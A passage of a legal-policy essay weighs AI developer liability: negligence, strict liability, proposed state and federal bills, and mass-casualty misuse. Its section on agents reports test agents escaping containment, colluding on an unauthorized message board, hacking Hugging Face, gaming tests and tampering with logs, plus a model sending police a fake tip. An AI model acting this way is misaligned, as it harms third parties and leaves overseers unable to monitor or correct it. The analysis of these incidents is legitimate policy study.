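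These precedents are weaker when the developer itself was running the model. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to automate its own research, and the model escapes onto the internet and disables hospital computers. The company has sold nothing, and there is no criminal to blame. If the company had also followed the best known safety practices, its argument for keeping the negligence standard would be fairly weak. Judges seem much more likely to extend the doctrine to an accident like this than to every harm someone causes with a chatbot.

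### What strict liability adds to negligence

Under strict liability, claimants would no longer have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. The Future of Life Institute argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when a few companies hold the evidence. "Impossible" is an exaggeration, since claimants can demand documents once they sue, but the search is expensive and the evidence may not survive. Courts have taken lost evidence seriously before. Posner distinguished Indiana Harbor from a Washington case in which a petrol tanker exploded and destroyed any evidence of the cause.

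Strict liability can also affect how much people engage in a risky activity. Weil writes in Noema that if he runs someone over in his SUV, the court in a negligence case will ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects courts to be just as unwilling to ask whether a developer should have trained or released its model at all.

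Suppose a new model would earn its developer $60 million but has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, even after every known precaution. The developer has $100 billion, so it could pay for the harm. The expected harm is $100 million, which exceeds the profit. Under negligence, if a court looks only at precautions, the developer owes nothing, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $40 million by releasing the model, so it holds the model back or looks for a new way to make it safer.

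Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can cover a developer's decision to release an AI system. He argues that social norms allow a driver to take the scenic route but don't give a company similar permission to release a dangerous system. He adds that a developer who called the danger impossible to prevent might even invite punitive damages. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, without distinguishing between the amount of an activity and the care taken over it. If Ramakrishnan is right, strict liability adds less than Weil thinks, though victims would still have to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable.

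### The burden on useful models

The main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the model in the last example is also worth $200 million to its users beyond what they pay for it. Society gains $260 million in profit and other benefits at an expected cost of $100 million, so releasing the model is now a good idea. But under strict liability the developer still expects to lose $40 million, so it does not release the model. Under negligence, a jury that weighed everything correctly would find the release reasonable.

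Ramakrishnan thinks the objection is especially strong for general-purpose models, which help people in many ways. Strict liability could also distort which questions a model answers. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm himself, it has reason to make the model refuse such questions far too often. Ramakrishnan also cites evidence that liability drove some vaccines off the market.

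In Noema, Weil answers that customers can pay for the benefits through higher prices, so liability will slow developers down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. This holds only if developers can charge for most of the good they do. Weil proposes that governments subsidise benefits that developers can't charge for. A large enough grant would make the release in the example worthwhile for the developer, but Ramakrishnan points out that it would not make the model any more likely to discuss medicine. Even a heavily subsidised developer saves money each time its model refuses a risky question. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change that, and a government seems unlikely to run one.

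A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power company by itself may qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that can find flaws in complicated code, or only in simple code, would. He thinks judges would end up assessing how risky each capability was and how good the reasons for releasing it were, as they already do in negligence cases.

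### Open weights and uncertain causes

Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify, so they have little control over what others do with them. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts an open-weight model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He finds it hard to believe that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had some reason to distrust the university. Courts have been reluctant to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for the defective machines that other companies build with them, partly because nobody could insure against every possible use.

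Publishing weights also has benefits that a developer cannot charge for. It lets independent researchers study a model's inner workings, and defenders may gain more than attackers from a model that finds software flaws. But a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copied it. If the rule exempted open-weight developers, a company could escape liability by publishing its most dangerous model instead of selling access to it.

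Strict liability would not make causation easier to prove. In Noema, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for long and complicated chains of events. That is a reason not to rely on strict liability alone, but not a reason to prefer negligence, which requires victims to prove carelessness as well as causation.

### The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill

A legislature can declare an activity abnormally dangerous without applying the Restatement tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a template for a state law that would do this. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, presented it in July 2026. It has no legal force unless a legislature passes it.

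The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, and makes the developer strictly liable if the model causes catastrophic harm. Any one of these results is enough:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

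The deaths or injuries can come from a single event or add up over any twelve months across all of one developer's models, so the bill is broader than its title suggests. A chatbot that gives medical advice to tens of millions of people might contribute to 100 separate deaths in a year without anything most people would call a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan's objection about useful medical models would then apply in full. The threshold also means that if an infection from the laboratory accident described earlier killed 99 people, their families would have to use ordinary tort law, but one more death could give all the families a strict liability claim.

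A company counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and develops or controls a frontier model. The model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. The 10^26 figure is in brackets, so each state can choose its own. A fixed computing threshold is easy to check, but developers keep building more capable models with the same computing power, so a company that never crossed the threshold may still produce a dangerous model.

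If several frontier developers helped create a model, for example one that trained the original and another that made it more capable, a victim can collect the full award from any of them. The developer that pays can then recover money from the others in proportion to their contributions to the harm. The bill excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote for a reasonable jury to consider it a proximate cause. It also exempts ordinary users, universities, cloud providers and companies that build products on someone else's model, though they remain liable under other laws.

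Open-weight developers are liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by models that other people derive from theirs. The general rule has no five-year limit and doesn't expressly require foreseeability. The bill doesn't specify whether the open-weight clause replaces the general rule or applies alongside it. If it replaces the rule, publishing a model would expose the developer to slightly less liability than selling access to it. If both apply, the five-year limit would have very little effect.

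Developers would have few defences. They could not escape liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, or by proving that they had tested it carefully. They could still deny that the model caused the harm or that the harm met the threshold. There would be no cap on damages, whereas Trout, for example, would combine strict liability with one. A victim would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. The state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more if critical infrastructure was involved.

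The bill overrides any contract that would force victims into arbitration or limit their claims. It also voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability under the act. The institute says this is meant to stop large developers from pushing their liability onto smaller companies. Read literally, the clause would also void a developer's liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer. A court might read it more narrowly, but a legislature that wants developers to be insured should add an exception.

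### Rhode Island's bills

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with expensively modified versions of them. It set no minimum level of harm, but it protected only people who were not using the model.

The developer would be strictly liable if the model did something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if a human adult had done it. This would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could have anticipated it. For example, a company might ask a model to win new customers, and the model might break into a rival's computers without being told to. A human employee who did that would be committing a crime, so the developer would have to compensate the rival for the harm, even if it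 had tested the model carefully. A jury could presume that the model had whatever state of mind a human acting in the same way would have had.

The developer could defend itself by showing either that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that it had merely performed worse than its user hoped, as when it misses a disease that a competent doctor might also have missed. Liability under this bill depends heavily on how well the model behaved, and the developer's own care is irrelevant. The bill would therefore suit a loss-of-control accident better than a bioweapon attack, which the user would have intended, while the institute's bill could cover both.

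The sponsors' announcement, published by the Rhode Island General Assembly, said the bill would close a loophole and quoted Weil's endorsement of it as balanced and "innovation-friendly". The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed it, arguing that the original developer can see little or nothing of how other companies use its model. That is a fair objection for many open-weight releases, but less so for a developer that runs the model on its own servers and can monitor its use.

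Neither chamber voted on the bill. In February 2025, a House committee recommended holding it for further study (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025). The Senate version received the same recommendation in March (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025).

In February 2026, four representatives introduced a new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which went to the House Judiciary Committee. The bill drops the computing threshold and protects users as well as bystanders. But it also turns the two defences into complete protection from liability, including under existing law, so a developer that had skipped its safety tests could escape a negligence claim by showing that its model had behaved as well as a careful human would. The defences also still use the term "covered model", which the bill no longer defines, so it is unclear which systems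 they apply to.

### Product liability bills

Other proposals would make it easier to sue over a defective model without making developers pay for every catastrophe. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the Future of Life Institute's second model bill, classifies a frontier model as a product, even if its developer supplies it as an online service. It also treats the model's harmful outputs as part of the product, so the family in the laboratory case could base their claim on the wrong answer itself.

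The family would still have to prove a defect. The bill requires courts to consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, how well the developer protected it against theft and misuse, and how thorough and independent its testing was. Following the state of the art would not automatically protect a developer whose model fell short on these points. A very careful developer would be much more likely to avoid liability under this bill than under the institute's strict liability bill.

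The product bill has no minimum level of harm, and companies that distribute or deploy a defective model can be liable alongside its developer. If another company substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and the alteration caused the harm, that company takes the developer's place as manufacturer. The original developer must prove this, and routine fine-tuning doesn't count.

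Developers would also have to keep their test results and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. The institute's strict liability bill has no such rule, although its claimants would still have to prove causation and would find the logs just as useful. A legislature could easily add the rule to the bill.

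The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarises a bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley. The bill would let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. It covers AI systems generally, not only frontier models. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

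Under the AI LEAD Act, which senators proposed in 2025, a victim could make the company that deployed a model pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would give victims of a catastrophe another source of money, but a small business could end up liable for a frontier developer's mistake, with only a claim against a bankrupt company to recover its loss. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

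Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader proposal, the Trump America AI Act, in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), a law firm alert published two days later, describes it as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Blackburn had not formally introduced it by then. Under the draft, claimants could sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, and could recover for financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would not have to prove that a safer one existed. That could help the victims of a model whose dangers nobody yet knows how to remove, although they would still have to show that the design met that standard.

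## Liability when AI agents cause harm no one instructed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, although no human had told them to. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The victim was Hugging Face, an American company that maintains a large open repository of AI models and datasets (Sherman, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, 2026).

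### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 in a blog post that described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported on July 21 that the attackers were its own agents and had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then sent investigators to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave a Senate subcommittee the main figures on September 30, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). OpenAI had launched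 about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents also found ways to cheat on their tests and tried for days to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

The harm to Hugging Face appears to have been purely financial. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to help build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Because the harm was modest but the conduct was alarming, the incident could also qualify for extra damages after a near-miss.

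AI companies have disclosed several instances of their models hacking government websites and outside companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, as Stanciuc notes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

### Negligence in testing and containment

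If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could prove causation more easily than most victims of AI harm, because no criminal chose the target and OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own. Hugging Face would still have to name a precaution that would have prevented the attack or cut it short. It could argue that OpenAI should have checked the isolation of its test environment more thoroughly, or watched for agents contacting outside systems and stopped the test when they did.

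OpenAI could reply that the agents were hiding what they did, so better monitoring might have missed it too. That defence would be stronger for an attack lasting minutes than for one lasting days. It would also raise the question of why OpenAI ran so many agents before it could monitor them reliably.

OpenAI has a weak argument that the incident was unforeseeable, even though both companies called it unprecedented. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so it had good reason to expect that they might hack something if they got out. The next developer to lose control of its agents will have an even weaker argument, because it will know what happened at Hugging Face.

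Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that product liability might also be a way to hold AI companies accountable. Product liability fits this incident badly because OpenAI was running the agents itself and had not sold them to anyone for the test. It would fit better if a business had bought an agent that then attacked a stranger.

### When the loss is only financial

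Hugging Face might not recover much money even if it clearly proved carelessness. After a break-in, a company pays engineers to investigate and repair its systems, and it may lose customers. Negligence law usually doesn't compensate for losses like these unless they result from an injury or damage to property. A claimant could argue that corrupted files are damaged property, but this is harder to argue for files that an intruder only copied.

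Other businesses that depended on the victim would have an even weaker claim. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses could not recover purely economic losses in negligence after a huge gas leak drove their customers out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. If an agent shut down a cloud provider for a week, shops that lost sales would face the same objection.

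Courts limit claims for purely financial loss partly because such losses can spread almost without end. That worry is sensible for a single careless act, but the limit leaves a large gap for AI agents, which can do enormous financial damage without causing any physical harm.

Trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with someone's movable property, can apply to computers. But it requires intentional interference, and in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not trespass unless they harmed the computers or impaired their functioning. Hugging Face might be able to show such harm, but intent would be much harder to prove.

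### Why an AI agent is not an employee

If a human employee of OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI could be liable even if its managers had been careful. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, which gives it a reason to choose, train and supervise them well. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI developer, which shapes its agents' behaviour far more closely than an employer shapes its employees'.

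The rule is difficult to apply to AI because it transfers liability from one legal person to another. An employee owes other people a duty of care and can breach it, but an AI agent is not a legal person and owes no duties, so there is no liability to transfer. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, OpenAI is responsible for how it used its agents, so the question is again whether it was negligent.

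California has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI was to blame. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill would do the same, under a rule that it is never a defence that a model "acted on its own". But victims would still need grounds for a claim. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless, or rely on a law that imposes liability regardless of carelessness.

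If a court did treat the agents as employees, it would have to decide whether the hack was part of their job. Many courts ask whether the employee was at least partly trying to serve the employer, and OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on its tests were working against it. California courts ask more broadly whether the harm was a foreseeable risk of the employer's business. Hacking by agents seems to be a foreseeable risk of running a hacking evaluation.

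It is also unclear who the employer would be when a customer runs the agent. A retailer might ask an agent to find out why its deliveries are late, and the agent might break into a courier's computers. The retailer would have chosen the task and given the agent internet access, but the developer would have trained the agent and should know more about how it behaves. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it "remains unsettled" whether developers are responsible for preventing such harm or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

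Rhode Island's 2025 bill came close to vicarious liability, because it held a model's conduct to human standards without treating the model as a person. This approach is promising for cases where an agent breaks into a computer, because people already know that doing so is wrong. It would be harder to apply to tasks that no human could do, because there is no human standard of care for them.

### Hacking laws and intent

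The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, is mostly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue for compensatory damages and court orders. Losses under the act include the cost of responding to an attack and restoring data, as well as revenue lost when service is interrupted. A victim can generally sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. The act therefore covers much of the financial loss that negligence law leaves out.

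But the victim must show that somebody violated the act. The provisions that best fit a break-in require intentional access to a computer without authorisation, though some require no intent to cause damage. OpenAI's staff did not ask the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it, and no established rule lets a court use an AI agent's goals instead.

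A developer that discovered such an attack and let it continue would face a much greater risk of liability, since its staff would then know what the agents were doing. This gives developers an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, similar to the disincentive to investigate that Ramakrishnan describes. The act also expressly bars civil suits under it for negligent software design, so victims can't avoid the intent requirement by arguing that a developer built its agents carelessly.

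On September 29, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. It seeks an order barring the company and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. The group did not ask for damages, so a victory would not reimburse Hugging Face. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

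Ohm also mentioned the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. The commission doesn't have to prove a hacker's intent, but it has to bring the case, because victims can't sue under the federal law that grants this power.

At the hearing, Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations, but he still wanted Congress to act because the courts would take time to produce a clear answer. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he suggested letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the hacking act for damages and losses from an agent's cyberattack. He would add strict liability for deaths, serious physical injuries and, according to Liu, damage to critical infrastructure. This division is sensible because it would help a company like Hugging Face without making developers strictly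 liable for every financial loss their agents cause.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, put his own position more simply: "if you break it, you pay for it." His bill is less strict than that. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, with separate tests for the companies that operate agents and those that develop them. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the tests:

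- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and it knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

The test for developer liability is essentially negligence. Negligence is easier for a victim to prove than the "reckless design" standard that Roll Call attributed to Hawley's plan before the announcement, because recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk. Frontier developers routinely test whether their models can hack, so they could rarely deny knowing about the ability, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

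In the delivery example, the retailer would probably escape liability because it had no idea that the agent would attack the courier. The developer would have to pay if it had neglected reasonable safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both operator and developer, and the victim would have found the developer's test easier to use. However, the bill would probably not apply to that incident, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment and courts presume that new civil liability applies only to later conduct.

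The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers. Private victims would presumably sue under the hacking act's existing civil provision, which would let them recover the cost of repairs and other financial losses. But the act bars suits over negligent software design, so the bill would need to override that bar for victims to sue a careless developer under this provision.

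Murphy said executives could go to prison if their products caused harm. The threat of prison could deter them even if their company can't pay for the damage, but prison is a severe penalty for carelessness, particularly when nobody knows how to make a capable agent reliably safe. A developer might respond by making its agents refuse legitimate security work, which often requires the same skills as an attack.

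The bill is also narrow. It covers only hacking, so it would not help someone arrested because an agent sent the police a fake tip. It also would not help people harmed by agents whose developer took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of them.

### The CLAIM Act draft

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. The standard is therefore strict liability, but a court would not have to decide whether developing AI is an abnormally dangerous activity.

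A third party such as the courier, who never agreed to use the agent and had no chance to supervise it, could seek damages from the developer without proving which safeguard had failed. This rule suits agents whose behaviour their developers can't yet predict better than the Hawley and Murphy bill does, and it gives developers a reason to delay releasing such agents. Like any strict liability rule, it may also lead developers to hold back useful agents.

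Whether victims can recover purely financial losses matters at least as much as the standard of fault. If the final law covered only physical harm, Hugging Face would gain little from it. If it covered every sale lost after an agent disabled a cloud provider, one incident could bankrupt a developer. A middle course would compensate direct victims for repairs and interrupted business, but not everyone who relied on those victims.

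Trahan's text is a discussion draft, a version that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

### The Trump administration's position

In a framework published in March 2026, the White House opposed holding AI developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools and urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. By the autumn, senior officials were citing liability as a reason not to regulate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, also argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

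The two positions can be partly reconciled. The March framework protected developers from liability for what other people do with their models, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone misusing them. An administration could consistently shield a developer from liability for a customer's crime and still hold it liable when its own agents escape. But Bessent's statement has no exception for misuse, and it is hard to rely on liability for safety while worrying about too much liability.

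President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On September 29, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety values. Trump called it "morally binding", but it gives victims no legal basis to sue. On October 9, after Anthropic's disclosure, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Eastland notes that the Force did not specify any consequences for companies that failed to comply.

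None of these statements changes what a victim has to prove. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show who is responsible for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that current law could leave nobody liable for an agent's conduct, even when a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime. He is right about a developer that took reasonable care and did not know what its agents were doing. A careless developer whose agents injured somebody would face a much greater risk from an ordinary negligence suit.

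Federal legislation could also weaken the law the administration is relying on, most of which is state law. The March framework called for one national AI standard but would still let states enforce their own laws on children, consumers and public safety. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress also displaced state tort claims and did not let victims enforce the new federal duty, a company like Hugging Face could have fewer ways to sue than it has now.

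## Liability when someone misuses a model to cause mass casualties

No human told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but when a criminal chooses the target and uses a model to prepare the attack, the developer can argue that the criminal alone caused the harm. Suppose a man with some training in biology bypasses a frontier model's safeguards and uses it to help make a virus. He releases the virus in an airport, and 5,000 people die, including him. He leaves no money, so the victims' families sue the developer for negligence.

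### A duty to strangers

A developer ordinarily owes a duty of care to anyone its conduct puts at risk of injury, including people it has never dealt with. The attacker's crime does not cancel that duty. Under section 19 of the Third Restatement, conduct can lack reasonable care because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. For example, leaving a loaded gun in a playground is careless because of what someone else may do with it.

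Judges can still end a case before a jury hears it by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. The commentary to section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes, recommends that judges consider duty for whole categories of claims when the defendant was doing ordinary business. Courts have ruled, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have a driving licence. A developer would argue that answering questions about biology is just as ordinary a business.

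If the misuse causes an epidemic, the developer could also cite *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. The infections were foreseeable, but the court feared an unmanageable number of claims. The precedent could weaken claims by the families of people who caught the virus weeks later in another city, but it is less of a threat to claims by the families of people who were in the airport.

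Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, or developers will withhold useful capabilities. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice goes on to steal from a crypto wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should pay merely for releasing it. But he calls it "indefensible" to hold that developers should never pay for misuse they could foresee. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that only particular applications should attract liability, not the underlying models. But under that rule, the families in the airport case would have nobody solvent to sue, because no application company stood between the model and the attacker.

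### Whether the safeguards were unreasonable

The families must name a precaution that the developer should have taken. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, and can also filter its answers, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. Ramakrishnan describes more restrictive options that companies already use. Anthropic sends questions on some topics to a weaker model, and OpenAI lets users do high-risk cybersecurity work if they verify their identity. The families could argue that the developer should have given detailed help with dangerous viruses only to verified laboratories.

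Suppose this restriction would cost the developer and legitimate researchers $50 million a year, and would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion epidemic by 1 in 1,000. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, so leaving it out would be unreasonable. If the restriction cut the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it would cost five times what it saved. Nobody can measure such small chances accurately, so a jury would probably rely heavily on what other developers do.

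The attacker's method also matters. Users have long evaded safeguards by presenting a request as fiction, so a developer would look careless if that still worked on its model. The developer would have a better defence if the attacker used a technique that nobody had seen before.

### Proving uplift

Even if the developer was careless, the victims' families have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. The developer will reply that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. Researchers call what a model adds beyond a search engine or a textbook "uplift".

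Civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not. Let q be the chance that an attacker like this one succeeds without the model, and r the chance that he succeeds with it. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the share of successful attacks that needed the model is

(r − q) / r

The model's share of the risk is more than half only if the model more than doubles the chance of success. Some American courts use the same arithmetic for toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the claimant's risk of disease. If the model raises the chance from 1% to 1.8%, its share is 44% and the families lose, but if it raises the chance to 2.2%, its share is 55% and they can recover in full. A developer whose model nearly doubles the risk of an epidemic could therefore owe nothing, which is a serious gap in deterrence.

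Developers' own tests would be important evidence. In January 2024, OpenAI reported an experiment in which 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students, worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Compared with using the internet alone, adding GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. That result would help a defendant. In a test Anthropic reported in May 2025, people planning how to acquire a bioweapon scored 63% on average with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with the internet alone. Those scores are for written plans, and a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. If they were chances of success, the formula would give 60%, enough for the families to win.

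In a mid-2025 trial, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a developer could not safely rely on that trial to defend a newer model.

These tests measure average uplift, whereas the chat logs would show how the model helped this attacker. If he had failed with textbooks for a year and succeeded a week after the model corrected his method, a jury could find causation even if the average uplift was small. The tests may matter more as evidence of what the developer knew.

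The developer could also argue that if its model had refused, the attacker would have used a rival's. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-weight models would match his company's new hacking capabilities within eighteen months. If the same happens in biology, it will become harder to prove that any one developer's model gave an attacker uplift. A court might reject the argument if the rival had also been careless, but that would be harder if the rival had released its model responsibly.

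### The attacker's crime

Older cases often treated a deliberate crime as the sole legal cause of the harm. According to the RAND primer, most courts now ask whether the crime was foreseeable. The Third Restatement's test is whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If the safeguards were inadequate because a terrorist might use the model to make a virus, a terrorist attack on an airport with such a virus meets that test.

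Courts have ruled both ways on whether companies can be liable for mass-casualty attacks committed by others. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, claimants sued the companies they said had made the bombers' fertilizer. Two federal appeals courts rejected the claims, partly because they thought the companies could not have foreseen the attacks. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York let people injured on the ground on September 11, and the families of those who died there, sue airlines and airport security companies. He reasoned that careless passenger screening foreseeably endangered people below as well as those on board.

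A frontier developer is more like the airlines than the fertilizer makers, because it has safeguards specifically to stop attackers. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test for misuse, including whether their models made weapons easier to develop. A company that made that promise can hardly claim that it didn't foresee someone trying to misuse its model this way.

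A jury may also divide the blame. In 2005, a New York jury found the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68% responsible for the 1993 bombing and the terrorists 32%. The state's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011 because the authority had governmental immunity, a defence that a private developer would not have. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the split could greatly affect how much the victims' families recover, because they might collect nothing from the attacker.

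### The immunity of gun makers

The US Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. One exception applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on gun sales or marketing and the violation causes the harm. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and settled for $73 million in 2022.

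Mexico tried to use the same exception, arguing that American manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who supplied drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted. Knowing that some dealers broke the law and failing to do more about it was not enough to make the manufacturers liable.

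The 2005 act covers guns and ammunition, so an AI developer cannot use it. Congress has not passed an equivalent immunity for AI, though the White House's March 2026 framework opposed holding developers liable for misuse by third parties. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would give some developers a conditional shield from liability.

Developers could still borrow arguments from cases that gun makers won under ordinary tort law. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because they had little control over the criminals. That reasoning fits a developer that publishes its model's weights. It fits OpenAI much less well when somebody misuses ChatGPT, because the company can read the conversation and close the account.

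### The immunity of online platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an internet service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. It would usually protect a forum whose user posted instructions for making a poison. But it doesn't protect a company that helped create the information. A model that finds the mistake in a user's own experiment is doing more than repeating what other people wrote in its training data, though its developer could argue otherwise in its defense.

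Platforms have also won without this immunity. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law, claiming they had aided and abetted the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and their services had too little connection to the attack.

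A developer would also argue that it had treated the attacker like any other user. But a model that helps one person with his experiment gives him much more help than a recommendation algorithm does. The families would struggle to prove knowledge, because aiding and abetting requires deliberate help and the developer's staff may never have seen the conversation. They would have a much better claim if staff had flagged the account and left it open. The rulings in *Taamneh* and the Mexico case do not decide negligence claims, which do not require deliberate help.

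### The Florida State University suits

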